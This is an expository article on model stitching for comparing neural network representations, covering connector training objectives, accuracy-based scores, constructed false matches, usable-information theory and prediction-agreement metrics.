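# Success criteria for model stitching beyond task accuracy

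## Model stitching and the accuracy test

Model stitching is a way to compare two trained neural networks. A researcher joins the first part of one network to the last part of another through a small trainable connector, then tests the hybrid on the second network's task. If the hybrid keeps most of the second network's accuracy, researchers usually conclude that the two networks encode their inputs in compatible ways. That conclusion is open to dispute because the connector is also trained and may reach a good score even if the two networks' encodings do not match.

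### Layers, activations and representations

A neural network computes its answer in a sequence of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights learned in training, and passes a new list to the next layer. The numbers a layer outputs for a given input are its activations. An image classifier, for example, starts from pixel values and ends with one probability per class. A network with $m$ layers is a composition of functions, $f = f_m \circ \dots \circ f_1$, with the first layer on the right because it acts first.

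A representation is the rule that takes any input to its activations at a chosen layer. Stitching began with a question that Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) asked about image classifiers in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*. Two networks that start from different random weights and train on the same images end up with different weights, but do they hold the same information in a different arrangement? Lenc and Vedaldi called two representations $\phi$ and $\phi'$ equivalent if a single map $E$ satisfies $\phi'(x) \approx E\phi(x)$ for every input $x$. Such a map always exists when $\phi$ is invertible, but it may be very complicated, so the useful test is whether a simple map is enough.

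### Building a stitched network

The procedure starts from two trained networks, a sender $f$ and a receiver $g$. The researcher freezes all their weights and picks a layer in each at which to cut. Write $f_{\text{early}}$ for the sender's layers up to its cut and $g_{\text{late}}$ for the receiver's layers after its cut. The connector $T$ goes between them, and the stitched network is

$$h = g_{\text{late}} \circ T \circ f_{\text{early}}.$$

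An input runs through the sender's early layers, $T$ converts the resulting activations into the format of the receiver's cut layer, and the receiver's late layers, $g_{\text{late}}$, turn them into a prediction. Training changes only $T$. The hybrid doesn't use the receiver's own early layers, $g_{\text{early}}$, but for every input they provide reference activations, the ones $g_{\text{late}}$ received when the receiver was trained as a whole.

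Stitching requires some connector even in easy cases. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, pointed out that if two networks were identical except for the order of their neurons, plugging one straight into the other would fail. They also considered retraining all of the receiver's late layers on top of the sender. Those layers have so much freedom that the stitched network can be accurate whatever the sender supplies, and in their tests this method could fail to distinguish a trained sender from a random one. The connector therefore has to be flexible enough to undo a reordering of neurons but too weak to do the task itself.

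The connector $T$ is usually an affine map, meaning a matrix multiplication plus a constant offset. In a convolutional image network, a layer's activations form a stack of grids called channels, one for each filter. The connector is a 1×1 convolution, which applies the same affine map at every grid position to turn the sender's channel values there into the receiver's. With 64 channels on both sides, $T$ has 64 × 64 weights and 64 offsets, or 4,160 numbers. An unrestricted affine map between two such stacks with 32×32 grids would need over four billion. In a transformer, which splits its input into units called tokens and keeps a vector for each, the connector applies one affine map to every token separately. Balogh and Jelasity (2024) describe both constructions in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, and they resize the grids by interpolation first if the two layers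 differ in height and width.

Bansal and colleagues checked that a connector of this size cannot learn the task on its own. They stitched an untrained network into a trained receiver, and the stitched network did badly, especially at later layers. This control has become standard.

### Three training objectives

Hard-label matching trains the connector on the true class labels, as if $h$ were an ordinary classifier with almost all of its weights frozen. With $h_k(x)$ for the probability that the stitched network assigns to class $k$, it solves

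$$\min_T \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[-\log h_y(x)\big],$$

where $y$ is the correct class of input $x$ and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data. Lenc and Vedaldi trained their connectors this way.

Soft-label matching replaces the true label with the receiver's original output probabilities:

$$\min_T \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[-\sum_k g_k(x)\,\log h_k(x)\Big].$$

This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities, up to a term that $T$ cannot affect. The two objectives reward different predictions wherever the receiver is wrong. If the receiver classifies an image of a cat as a dog, soft labels pull the stitched network towards "dog" and hard labels pull it towards "cat". Training a connector on hard labels therefore directly rewards it for correcting the receiver.

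Direct matching ignores outputs altogether and fits the connector to the receiver's activations:

$$\min_T \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big\|\,T(f_{\text{early}}(x)) - g_{\text{early}}(x)\,\big\|.$$

For an affine $T$, this is a least-squares problem with an exact solution. If the rows of $A$ hold the sender's activations (plus a column of ones for the offset) and the rows of $B$ hold the receiver's activations for the same inputs, the best matrix is $A^{\dagger}B$, where $A^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse of $A$. The calculation doesn't use gradient descent, the labels, or $g_{\text{late}}$.

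"Task loss matching" means output-based training, but papers differ on which labels it uses. Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) introduced the term in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* for training on the receiver's soft labels. They mentioned true labels as an alternative and reported that results under the two losses correlated very highly. Balogh and Jelasity use the term for training on true labels. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) found that the two losses can behave differently, especially in tests of what the networks ignore in their inputs, and so gave them separate names.

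Connectors can also be trained on other objectives. In *Model Alignment Search* (2025), for instance, the connector learns to make the receiver's late layers reproduce the *sender's* outputs.

### What the usual scores compare

Bansal and colleagues score a stitch by its stitching penalty. Let $\mathcal{L}$ be a loss such as the error rate on test images, and $\mathcal{S}$ the family of permitted connectors. The penalty is

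$$\min_{T \in \mathcal{S}} \mathcal{L}(g_{\text{late}} \circ T \circ f_{\text{early}}) - \mathcal{L}(g),$$

the best stitched loss minus the receiver's own loss. A penalty of zero or below means that the sender's early layers serve the receiver at least as well as its own did. (Bansal and colleagues wrote "non-negative" at this point, which must be a slip given the formula.) On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images in ten classes, networks that differed only in their random starting weights stitched together with penalties of up to about 3 percentage points. Negative penalties occur as well. When they took early layers from a network trained on 25,000 images and stitched them into one trained on 10,000, the hybrid beat the receiver. A negative penalty is hard to read as a simple match, since a connector that reproduced the receiver's activations exactly would also reproduce its error rate.

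Csiszárik and colleagues instead report relative accuracy, the stitched network's accuracy divided by the receiver's. Guessing alone can earn a high relative accuracy on some datasets. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces with 40 yes-or-no attributes per picture, always guessing the more common answer is right 80.5% of the time, a relative accuracy of 87.63%. When they stitched a network trained on ImageNet, a large set of everyday photographs, into a CelebA network, the relative accuracy at the last layer they tested was 97.02%, only about three quarters of the way from guessing to the receiver's accuracy. The same figure would be far more impressive on CIFAR-10, where guessing is right 10% of the time.

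*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (Insulla, Huang and Rosasco, 2025) defines excess stitching risk as the lowest risk (expected squared error) of the stitched network minus the lowest risk that any network in the receiver's family could reach. Bansal and colleagues instead subtract the loss of the receiver actually trained. Suppose, in terms of accuracy, that the stitched network is right on 90% of inputs, the receiver on 92%, and the best possible network of the receiver's kind on 94%. The penalty is then 2 points, the relative accuracy 97.8%, and the excess 4 points. Two of those 4 points reflect the receiver's imperfect training and have nothing to do with the sender. In practice nobody knows the best possible accuracy, so excess stitching risk is mainly useful for proofs.

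Two of those proofs affect how to interpret a good score. In the first, $g_{\text{late}}$ is linear, as it is when the cut falls just before a network's output layer. A linear connector followed by a linear output layer is itself a linear output layer, so training the connector amounts to fitting a new output layer on the sender. Under the proof's assumptions, the best stitched risk equals the sender's own best risk, so the score carries no information about the receiver's representation.

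The second result concerns cuts further back. Let $\Delta$ be the smallest mean squared error with which a linear map can predict the receiver's activations from the sender's, let $\kappa$ be the most by which $g_{\text{late}}$ can stretch the distance between two activations, and let $R$ be the receiver's risk, taking the receiver as the best of its family. Then

$$\text{stitched risk} \;\le\; R + \kappa^2\Delta + 2\kappa\sqrt{\Delta R}.$$

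If direct matching leaves only a small error, some connector must perform well. With $\kappa = 1$, $\Delta = 0.01$ and $R = 0.04$, the stitched risk cannot exceed 0.09. This bound is not tight, and $\kappa$ may be large for deep networks. Insulla and colleagues also note that the converse does not hold, because representations can be similar in the stitching sense but not in the alignment sense.

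### The objective and the criterion

All of these scores evaluate a finished connector without specifying how to train it. The objective is the training loss, and the criterion is the measurement used to decide whether the stitch succeeded. The stitching penalty blurs this distinction because its definition includes a minimum over connectors of the same loss that serves as the score. Csiszárik and colleagues kept the two separate. They described stitching as an evaluation framework that doesn't specify how the connector is obtained, and they trained connectors on soft labels but measured accuracy on the true labels.

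Any objective for fitting a connector can be paired with any criterion for judging it. Balogh and Jelasity fit connectors by direct matching and judge them by both relative accuracy and the remaining distance between the two sets of activations. *Unsupervised Latent Space Alignment with Hyperspherical Geodesic Matching* (2026) fits its map from the geometry of 1,024 samples, without using information about which points in the two networks correspond. It still uses stitching accuracy as the criterion, and the scores come close to those of a fit that uses the correspondences.

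The same relative accuracy therefore means different things depending on the training objective. Suppose a stitch has a relative accuracy of 98%. If the connector was trained by direct matching, it cannot have learned anything from the labels, so the accuracy must come from how closely it approximates the receiver's activations. If it was trained by hard-label matching, the accuracy might come from that approximation or from anything else that lowers the classification loss.

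The meaning of a low score also depends on how the connector was trained. Csiszárik and colleagues found that soft-label training came close to the receiver's accuracy on ResNet-20, a small image classifier, while direct matching did far worse, with accuracy collapsing at several layers of the networks they tried. Direct matching uses least squares, which treats errors in all directions of activation space alike, although the late layers are most sensitive to only a few. It may therefore fail because a limited connector doesn't fit those few directions well enough. A failure under hard or soft labels is better evidence of a real mismatch, but it isn't conclusive, because training sometimes got stuck in poor solutions when the connector started from random weights. Starting from the direct-matching solution was more reliable.

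Criteria can also disagree about a single connector. Csiszárik and colleagues started one at the direct-matching solution, trained it on soft labels, and tracked its output loss and its fit to the receiver's activations. The output loss fell, and the fit got worse. The fit was bound to worsen because the connector started at the closest fit available, but the result shows that training traded closeness to the receiver's activations for better outputs.

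### Two explanations of a good score

One explanation of high stitched accuracy is compatibility, in which the sender's activations contain what the receiver's late layers use, in a form that a simple map can translate. Bansal and colleagues read their results roughly this way, with the qualification that the translation need only be right in the part of activation space that matters for the loss. The other explanation is compensation, in which the connector produces activations that make the late layers give the right answer but are not necessarily like the receiver's own.

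The second explanation comes from Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*. Earlier work had mostly joined corresponding layers of networks with the same design. Hernandez and colleagues trained all 16 small residual networks with between ten and eighteen layers on CIFAR-10. For each of the 256 ordered pairs, they stitched every block of the sender to every block of the receiver, using true labels. Accuracy was high whenever the sender's cut lay at the same relative depth as the receiver's or deeper, so a layer near the end of one network could replace a layer near the start of another. They had expected each layer to match one counterpart and perhaps its neighbours.

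They offered two accounts. The first is that the networks may keep more detail about the image than people assume, or that late layers may keep little beyond the class, so the connector only has to pass the class along. The second, which they named the hacking hypothesis, is that the connector gives the receiver unrealistic features that still produce the right classification. Passing the class along is already close to compensation. A late sender layer has largely sorted the images into ten groups, and an affine map might need only to move each group to a spot where the receiver's late layers output that class. Those spots need not resemble the activations of real images.

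The random-network control does not help here. Hernandez and colleagues found that random networks stitched poorly, apart from some combinations of layers at the extreme ends, yet the pattern across distant layers remained. The control shows that the connector cannot create class information out of nothing, but not what it does when a trained sender has already computed the class.

Their attempts to settle the matter were inconclusive. They compared ordinary connectors with connectors fitted directly to the receiver's activations, expecting the ordinary connectors' outputs to be many orders of magnitude further from those activations. The gap usually had the predicted sign, but it was smaller and less consistent than they had hoped. They also stitched intermediate layers back into a network's first layer, so that they could view the connector's output as an image, and found no clear pattern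 beyond a loss of detail with depth. The directly fitted connectors could not reach high accuracy even after thirty epochs of training, against four for the ordinary ones. Compensation would explain this, but so would direct matching being spent on directions that the receiver hardly uses.

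## Known false matches and what "compatible" can mean

Hernandez and colleagues could not separate compatibility from compensation, partly because nobody knew beforehand what their networks had in common. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, avoided this problem by building pairs that ought not to match. They controlled which cue each network could learn to use, then joined networks that used different cues. Accuracy often did not suffer.

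### Four constructed cases

Smith and colleagues trained their connectors on true labels. Each connector was a 1×1 convolution with batch normalisation (a rescaling of every channel) before and after it, as in Bansal and colleagues' work. Smith and colleagues called two networks compatible at a layer if the stitched network's test accuracy reached the receiver's.

The simplest case uses MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with coloured backgrounds added. In one version of the data, every 0 has a red background, every 1 a green one, and so on, so either colour or shape is enough to identify the label. A second version randomises the background and keeps the digit as the label, which forces a network to learn shape, while a third randomises the digit and uses the colour as the label. Smith and colleagues connected the earlier layers of a network trained on colour to the later layers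 of a network trained on digit shape, then trained and tested the connector on the version where both cues work. The digit-shape network alone classifies 97.8% of those images correctly. The stitched network gets 99.9% when the cut is before the first residual block, and it also beat the digit-shape network at the other four cut points they tried.

The colour network might still pass on traces of the digit's shape, even though it never needed them. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues took a sender trained on plain patches of colour and a receiver trained on ordinary greyscale MNIST, and trained and tested the connector only on colour patches. These images contain no digits, so the sender had no digit shape to pass on. The stitched network scored 100% at every cut, with a red patch now classified as "0", so a network trained only on grey digits can sort colours once it has a connector in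 front of it. The receiver's baseline was 99.0%, but the one-point difference means little because the baseline was measured on handwritten digits, which are much harder to tell apart than ten flat colours.

Smith and colleagues' most extreme case has no sender. For each class, they drew one random vector with the shape of a layer's activations and used thousands of noisy copies of it in place of a sender's activations. The receiver was a ResNet-50, a larger image classifier, trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, with a top-1 accuracy of 76.13% on photographs. When it received the clustered noise through a connector placed before the first block, its accuracy was only 4.77%. Accuracy was 4.11% with the connector before the second block, 96.59% before the third, and 100% at every later cut. They had not tuned the training and thought that longer training might have raised accuracy at the early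 cuts too. With a newer set of ImageNet weights, which has 80.86% accuracy on photographs, accuracy on the noise was 99.8% with the connector before the third block.

The last case joins a network to itself. Smith and colleagues trained a network on greyscale MNIST, cut it, and inserted a connector at the cut. They then trained the connector on the same images with every label moved up by one, so that an image of a 7 counts as an "8". The original network has to represent a 7 and an 8 differently to tell them apart, yet the connector learned to turn the representation of a 7 into one that the later layers classify as an 8. At late cuts the stitched network matched the original's 99% accuracy. At early cuts it always lost some accuracy on greyscale digits, although a network trained on colour patches sometimes reached a perfect score even when cut before the first block. When they tried all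 ten offsets on one network, every offset except zero gave a similar curve.

Smith and colleagues also ran less controlled experiments on harder data. They stitched an ImageNet network's layers into a network that recognises ten bird species from spectrograms of their song, just before its output layer. The combined network was 88.40% accurate on pictures from ten ImageNet classes, compared with the birdsong network's 77.98% on its own task. They also joined the first half of an autoencoder (a network that compresses an image and then redraws it) trained on pictures of clothing to the second half of one trained on digits. When given a picture of clothing, the combined autoencoder drew something like a digit. The researchers base their claims on the controlled experiments and offer these less controlled ones as supporting evidence, because with real data nobody knows what the networks have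 in common.

### Why the false matches succeed

Smith and colleagues attribute these results mainly to clustering. If each class's activations form a tight cluster, well separated from the others, the connector only has to move the clusters, as it might with a late sender layer that has already sorted the images by class. This can work whether the clusters come from colour, birdsong or a random number generator.

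They tested the idea by spreading out the noise clusters, which had a radius of 0.1 in the experiments above. With the cut before the third block of a small MNIST network, accuracy was 99.7% at a radius of 0.5, 97.3% at 0.9 and 96.0% at 1.0. The receiver's own accuracy was about 98%, so the choice of radius alone can put the score above or below the baseline. With a receiver trained on colour patches, accuracy fell from 99.8% to 96.6% over the same range. Both falls are in the direction the clustering account predicts, but they are under four points, so the test doesn't show that clustering is the whole explanation.

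More support comes from a pair of networks that rely on different cues in photographs. Standard ImageNet networks lean towards texture, while training on Stylized ImageNet, a version of the dataset with misleading local texture, pushes a network towards shape. Smith and colleagues stitched the standard network into the stylised one just before the output layer and got 74.34% on ordinary photographs. Stitching in the other direction gave 49.17% on stylised images. By their accuracy test, the first stitch succeeded against a baseline of 60.18% and the second failed against a baseline of 76.13%. But each score is a little below what the sender achieves alone on the same images (76.13% and 56.18%). Insulla and colleagues' result on linear late layers would lead one to expect this, because close to the output the stitch mostly measures how well the sender has sorted the classes.

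Smith and colleagues describe the connector and receiver together as a "complex but fixed probe". A probe is a small classifier trained on a layer's activations to find out what can be read from them. On this description, a good stitching score means roughly the same thing as a good probe score, except that the later part of the classifier comes from another network.

The same reasoning explains why the usual control, stitching in an untrained sender, can give false reassurance. Colour patches stay perfectly separable after passing through a ResNet-18 with random weights. A linear probe on those activations got 100% at every cut, as did the untrained network when stitched into the greyscale receiver. On greyscale digits, the probe's accuracy fell from about 98% at the early cuts to 82.88% just before the output layer, so an untrained sender has less to pass on. The control's result therefore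 depends on how easy the data are as well as on how weak the connector is. Bansal and colleagues ran it on ordinary photographs, where random layers destroy most of what a linear map could use.

### Accuracy above the receiver's own

Bansal and colleagues took a gain in accuracy to mean that the sender has the better representation. They listed this as an advantage of stitching over symmetric measures, which can show that two representations differ but not which is better. The same interpretation underlies their "more is better" finding, that layers from wider networks, or from networks trained on more data or for longer, improve a weaker network.

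Smith and colleagues stitched the two networks in both directions. On images where colour and shape agree, a sender trained on colour patches raised the digit-shape receiver's accuracy from 97.8% to 99.9%. With the roles reversed, the digit-shape sender raised the colour-patch receiver's accuracy from 68.6% to 98.5%. These gains do not show that the sender has a better representation than the receiver, because each network improved the other, and the digit-shape network also rose from 97.8% to 99.5% when stitched to itself.

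The 68.6% is somewhat suspect because that receiver had only ever seen blank patches. The white strokes of the digits probably disrupted it, so almost any trained connector might have helped. The other receivers showed no gain at this cut. The digit-shape sender only tied with the colour network, at 100%, and it lowered the accuracy of a network trained on both cues from 99.9% to 98.1%. Smith and colleagues do report gains for those two receivers at particular layers. The self-stitch is cleaner evidence because its two sides are identical, so any gain must come from the connector and its training data.

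Their further experiment, which stitched a different architecture, VGG19, to itself, suggests where the gain comes from. When the connector was trained on images with random background colours, accuracy barely changed. When it was trained on images whose background colours matched the labels, accuracy rose above the receiver's, and an untrained sender did even better. The receiver had learned to ignore colour because colour was useless in its own training. But colour was useful in the connector's training data, and the early layers still carried colour information. The connector therefore seems to have learned a new cue, which is a mild case of compensation even though the two representations are the same.

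A fairer baseline would be the receiver stitched to itself, with a connector trained on the same data. Against that baseline, the colour-patch sender gains 0.4 points over the digit-shape receiver's layers, compared with 2.1 points against the usual baseline. This doesn't overturn the "more is better" results, since CIFAR-10 had no planted cue for the connector to exploit, and the network trained on more images very likely has better features. But a gain in stitched accuracy can't establish that its features are better without the reverse stitch and the self-stitch.

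### Three meanings of compatibility

Researchers have meant at least three things by a match, and the meaning used determines whether the four cases count against stitching.

The weakest sense of "compatible" is *usable information*, meaning that the sender's activations contain what a simple predictor needs to get the labels right. *Preserved behaviour* is stronger and requires the receiver's late layers, fed through the connector, to behave as they did before on the same input, including making the same mistakes. The third sense, *shared features*, requires both networks to base their predictions on the same properties of the input.

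Smith and colleagues require similar networks to use the same features. They consider two networks different if one identifies birds by song and the other by appearance, or if one uses shape and the other plumage. They require this because networks tend to learn shortcuts, rules that hold in the training data but fail elsewhere. A comparison that cannot distinguish a shortcut from the intended rule will rate two networks as similar even when only one works in practice. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* takes the same view of what a meaningful similarity should reflect. Bansal and colleagues describe plugging one network's internals into another without much loss of performance, which suggests preserved behaviour, but their score measures only the loss.

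The four cases come out differently under the three meanings:

| Constructed case | Usable information | Preserved behaviour | Shared features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour network into digit-shape network | Yes | Largely, on the images scored | No |
| Colour patches into greyscale digit network | Yes | No | No |
| Clustered noise into ImageNet network | Yes, by construction | Cannot be checked, as there is no input image | No |
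| Network stitched to itself with shifted labels | Yes | No | Yes |

All four satisfy usable information, and accuracy is a reasonable measure of it, so anyone who means only that by compatibility can accept the high scores as correct. The dispute is about whether high accuracy also implies compatibility in the other two columns' senses.

The colour-into-shape case is the hardest for any criterion based on outputs. On the images that Smith and colleagues used for scoring, colour and shape always point to the same label, so the receiver and the stitched network can both output "3" even though the receiver uses the stroke and the stitched network uses the background. Their outputs would differ on a 3 with the background colour of a 5. Whether behaviour counts as preserved therefore depends heavily on which inputs one checks. If the stitched network behaved like the receiver on every conceivable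 image, it would have to respond to the same features, and the two stronger meanings of "compatible" would be nearly equivalent for the receiver's purposes.

Planted colours can also produce false matches on natural images. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* describes a sender trained on CIFAR-10 pictures, each with a small added pixel pattern whose colour predicts the class. On pictures without the pattern, this sender does barely better than chance. When it was stitched into an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and tested on pictures with the pattern, the two networks still appeared highly similar at deep layers. This held whether the connector was trained on hard labels, on soft labels or by direct matching, which uses no labels and only trains the connector to imitate the receiver's activations.

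In the shifted-label case, the two halves are compatible. They come from one network and share every feature, so a connector that changes nothing would join them perfectly. Smith and colleagues trained a different connector, which makes the receiver mislabel nearly every digit. A stitching score describes a particular connector, so judging the two networks also requires assuming that training found the right connector.

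Nobody can say which meaning is correct in general. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* lists the lack of an "oracle" notion of similarity among its limitations. An engineer who wants to reuse layers from one network in another may need only usable information. Someone who wants to apply an explanation of one network's decisions to another needs the two networks to share features.

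### The usable-information account

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, give the weakest meaning a precise form. They start from the idea that information only counts if a given kind of predictor can extract it. Let $Z$ be a network's activations and $Y$ the label, and fix a family of predictors, for instance all linear ones. Then

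$$\text{usable information} = H_0 - H_Z,$$

where $H_Z$ is the lowest average cross-entropy that any predictor in the family can reach from the activations, and $H_0$ is the lowest it can reach without seeing them. With ten equally common classes, a predictor that sees nothing is left with about 3.32 bits of uncertainty. If the best linear predictor brings that down to 0.5 bits, the activations hold 2.82 bits of linearly usable information. Activations can contain the label in a tangled form and still score near zero.

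The condition they tie to stitching comes from probability theory. Write $Z_1$ for the sender's activations and $Z_2$ for the receiver's. $Z_1$ is a *Markov blanket* between $Z_2$ and $Y$ if

$$I(Z_2; Y \mid Z_1) = 0.$$

In words, someone who already has the sender's activations learns nothing more about the label by also seeing the receiver's. Almudévar and Ortega call two representations functionally similar with respect to a task if this holds in both directions. They state that the sender is a Markov blanket exactly when it is perfectly stitchable, meaning that some connector lets the receiver's late layers reach the same loss as on the receiver's own activations.

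The proof makes two strong assumptions, that the receiver's late layers are the best possible predictor from the receiver's activations and that the connector can be any function. One direction of the proof is then simple. If the receiver's activations add no information about the label to the sender's, the sender's contain at least as much of that information, and an unrestricted connector can pass it to the receiver's late layers.

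The argument in the other direction has a gap. A perfect stitch does imply that the sender leaves no more uncertainty about the label than the receiver does, $H(Y \mid Z_1) \le H(Y \mid Z_2)$. The argument's conclusion, that the receiver's activations add nothing to the sender's, doesn't follow, because two representations can hold equal amounts of information about the label without holding the same information. Suppose a label has two equally common values, and the background colour and the digit's shape each indicate the right one 90% of the time, with independent errors. If one network reads only colour and the other only shape, a connector that passes the signal straight through stitches perfectly both ways. Yet each network alone leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty and the two together leave 0.26, so each would add something to the other and neither is a Markov blanket. The conclusion needs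 a further condition, such as the sender's activations determining the label completely.

That exception covers the colour-into-shape case, where colour and shape each determine the label. Each representation is therefore a Markov blanket for the other, and the pair is functionally similar by definition. The shifted-label case also counts as functionally similar, because a network's activations add no information to themselves and renaming the classes does not change the amount of information. The account therefore formalises usable information, but not preserved behaviour or shared features.

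Connectors are limited in practice, so Almudévar and Ortega adapt the definition. Their family of predictors contains the receiver's late layers alone and those same layers with any permitted connector in front. The usable information that the receiver's activations add to the sender's is then the stitching penalty measured in cross-entropy, that is, the stitched cross-entropy minus the receiver's own, or zero if that difference is negative. A sender that beats the receiver therefore scores zero, the same as one that only matches it, so the measure cannot be used to rank representations by their gains.

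A score between 0 and 1 can be computed by measuring relative accuracy in both directions and keeping the smaller value. Both directions need a good connector because one alone can show at most that one representation contains the information in the other. For example, a layer's output can always be computed from its input by applying the layer, but the input may not be recoverable from the output if the layer discards information. In 12,459 layer-to-layer comparisons among 58 vision networks, the difference between the two directions peaked at zero but had heavy tails, so many pairs stitched much better in one direction than in the other.

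Scoring each pair by the lower of its two relative accuracies would deal with much of what puzzled Hernandez and colleagues, whose late layers stitched well into early ones but less well the other way round. It would also exclude clustered noise, which has no second network to stitch back into. But it would not catch the false match between colour and shape. With the cut before the first block, the colour network stitched into the digit-shape network reached 99.9% against a baseline of 97.8%, and the reverse stitch reached 100% against 100%, so the lower relative accuracy is 1.

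Almudévar and Ortega also define a much stricter notion, representational similarity, by replacing the label with the whole input. Each network's activations must then contain everything the other's contain about the image. Tasks can range in detail from the label to the whole input, and they prove that networks similar on a detailed task are also similar on any coarser version of it. They checked this on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes in 20 groups. Similarity on the groups was at least as high as on the classes, apart from rare exceptions that they attribute to training noise. This suggests that a more detailed task would make a stitching test stricter. If the task were to name both the digit and the colour, on images where the two vary independently, a network that had kept only one of them could not pass. Representational similarity can be too strict, however, because two networks that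 rely on the same features can still differ in irrelevant detail. In their data, networks with high stitching scores often had low representational similarity.

### Testing a criterion on pairs with a known answer

Almudévar and Ortega prove that representational similarity, the share of one network's activations that a fitted map can predict from another's, never falls when the family of permitted maps grows. Two networks that look different when only rotations are allowed may look alike when affine maps are allowed. Because more permissive maps make good scores easier to get, it helps to know how much they reduce the ability to tell networks apart.

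Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, measured that effect in a neighbouring field that compares image networks with human judgement. They used the THINGS odd-one-out data, in which people saw three photographs at a time and picked the one that fitted least. Researchers predict these choices by fitting a linear map to the activations of a network's last layer, finding the most similar pair of images, and choosing the remaining image as the odd one out. They usually treat the network that predicts most accurately as the one most like people.

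Avitan and Golan tested the method on choices generated by networks instead of people. They first fitted 20 vision networks to about 4.5 million human judgements and adjusted each so that its answers varied as much as human answers do. They then had one network at a time generate choices, fitted all 20 to those choices from scratch, and recorded which predicted held-out choices best. If the method works, that should be the network that generated the data. They ran this test 600 times for each of 18 dataset sizes. Guessing would be right 5% of the time.

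With a few thousand choices, the right network won fewer than 20% of the contests. It still won fewer than half at 100,000 choices, the size of a typical small experiment, and fewer than 80% at 4.2 million. The errors were systematic, and OpenAI's CLIP ResNet-50 repeatedly won contests that other networks should have won. Avitan and Golan suspected that wider layers gave some networks an advantage, because the maps for those layers have more numbers to fit, but giving every network the same 500 inputs did not help. Their regression analysis linked the errors to how much the fitted map had to reshape a network's geometry. When a network needed a lot of reshaping to behave like people, other networks could predict its data better than it could.

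They also varied the map, from none, to one weight per unit, to a full matrix. Each step improved predictions of the human choices but lowered the chance of identifying the right network. With the full matrix, several networks came close to the limit set by human variability, and none was significantly better than the rest.

These experiments do not involve stitching. The fitted map predicts human choices instead of feeding a second network's late layers, and it is a full matrix on a final layer, not a 1×1 convolution. The percentages are specific to this set of 20 networks, and dropped to about 70% when Avitan and Golan added ten more. They point out that the candidates in a real experiment do not include the true model of human vision, so passing such a test is necessary but doesn't guarantee that a method works.

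The procedure carries over well to stitching, though. A criterion can be tested on pairs whose answer is known in advance. The test needs both true and false matches, because a criterion that rejected every pair would get every false match right. The identity stitch supplies a true match, and the constructed cases supply the false ones.

Smith and colleagues tested whether restraining the connector, by penalising the size of its weights, would help distinguish true matches from false ones. They compared a false pair, a colour network stitched into a digit network, with a true one, the colour network stitched to itself. Under a weak penalty, both scored at least 99.9% at all six cuts. Under a penalty ten times stronger, the false pair scored higher than the true pair at four of the six cuts. When the penalty was ten times stronger again, both pairs' scores collapsed at most cuts. The scores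 vary a lot from cut to cut, so the reversal may be partly training noise, but accuracy did not reliably distinguish the true match from the false one at any of the three settings.

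## Agreement with the receiver's predictions and errors

We can test directly whether a stitch preserves behaviour by comparing the stitched network's answers with the intact receiver's on each image. In their survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2025) note that other measures of how closely two networks' outputs match can replace accuracy in scoring a stitch.

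### Top-1 agreement and its bounds

Top-1 agreement is the share of test images on which two networks predict the same class. Researchers often report the share on which the predictions differ, called disagreement or churn. Both can be computed without the true labels, but the two networks' accuracies limit the values they can take.

Let $a$ be the stitched network's accuracy and $b$ the receiver's. The two networks agree whenever both are right. The stitched network is wrong on a share $1-a$ of the images and the receiver on $1-b$. If those errors all fall on different images, both networks are right on the remaining $a+b-1$, so they agree at least that often. They must disagree wherever exactly one of them is right. The more accurate network is right on $|a-b|$ more of the images than the other, so there are at least that many disagreements. Together,

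$$a + b - 1 \;\le\; \text{agreement} \;\le\; 1 - |a - b|,$$

with zero as the lower limit if $a+b-1$ is negative.

Two networks that are each 95% accurate must agree on at least 90% of images, even if they have no errors in common. If a stitched network and its receiver are both that accurate, 92% agreement is only a fifth of the way from this minimum to 100%, so the stitched network is not necessarily a close copy. If both were 60% accurate, the minimum would be 20%, and 92% agreement would be impressive.

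The upper bound on agreement matters when the stitched network is more accurate than its receiver. Smith and colleagues' stitch of a standard ImageNet network into a stylised one scored 14.16 percentage points above its receiver on ordinary photographs, so the stitched network and its receiver must disagree on at least 14.16% of those photographs. Success criteria that reward a gain in accuracy therefore can't also require full agreement.

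Klabunde and colleagues describe a score that allows for these limits, *min-max-normalised disagreement*. Writing $D$ for the observed disagreement, it is

$$\frac{D - |a-b|}{\min(2-a-b,\;1) - |a-b|}.$$

The score runs from zero, when the networks agree as often as their accuracies allow, to one, when they disagree as often as possible. Two networks that are each 95% accurate and agree on 92% of inputs score 0.08/0.10 = 0.8. Networks can score zero even if their predictions differ. In the stylised example, a stitched network that changed only the 14.16% of answers it had to change would score zero. Because the score ignores the accuracy gap, the two need to be read together.

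### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, wanted to know whether image classifiers and people solve the same task in the same way. Their measure, error consistency, records only whether each answer was right or wrong. The observed consistency $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of images on which both networks are right or both are wrong. Two networks whose errors were unrelated would still reach

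$$c_{\text{exp}} = ab + (1-a)(1-b)$$

by chance, so Geirhos and colleagues subtract this amount and rescale:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Cohen's kappa, a statistic from research on agreement between human raters, can be applied to whether two networks classify each image correctly. It is 1 if the networks err on exactly the same images, 0 if their errors overlap only as much as expected by chance, and negative if they overlap less than that.

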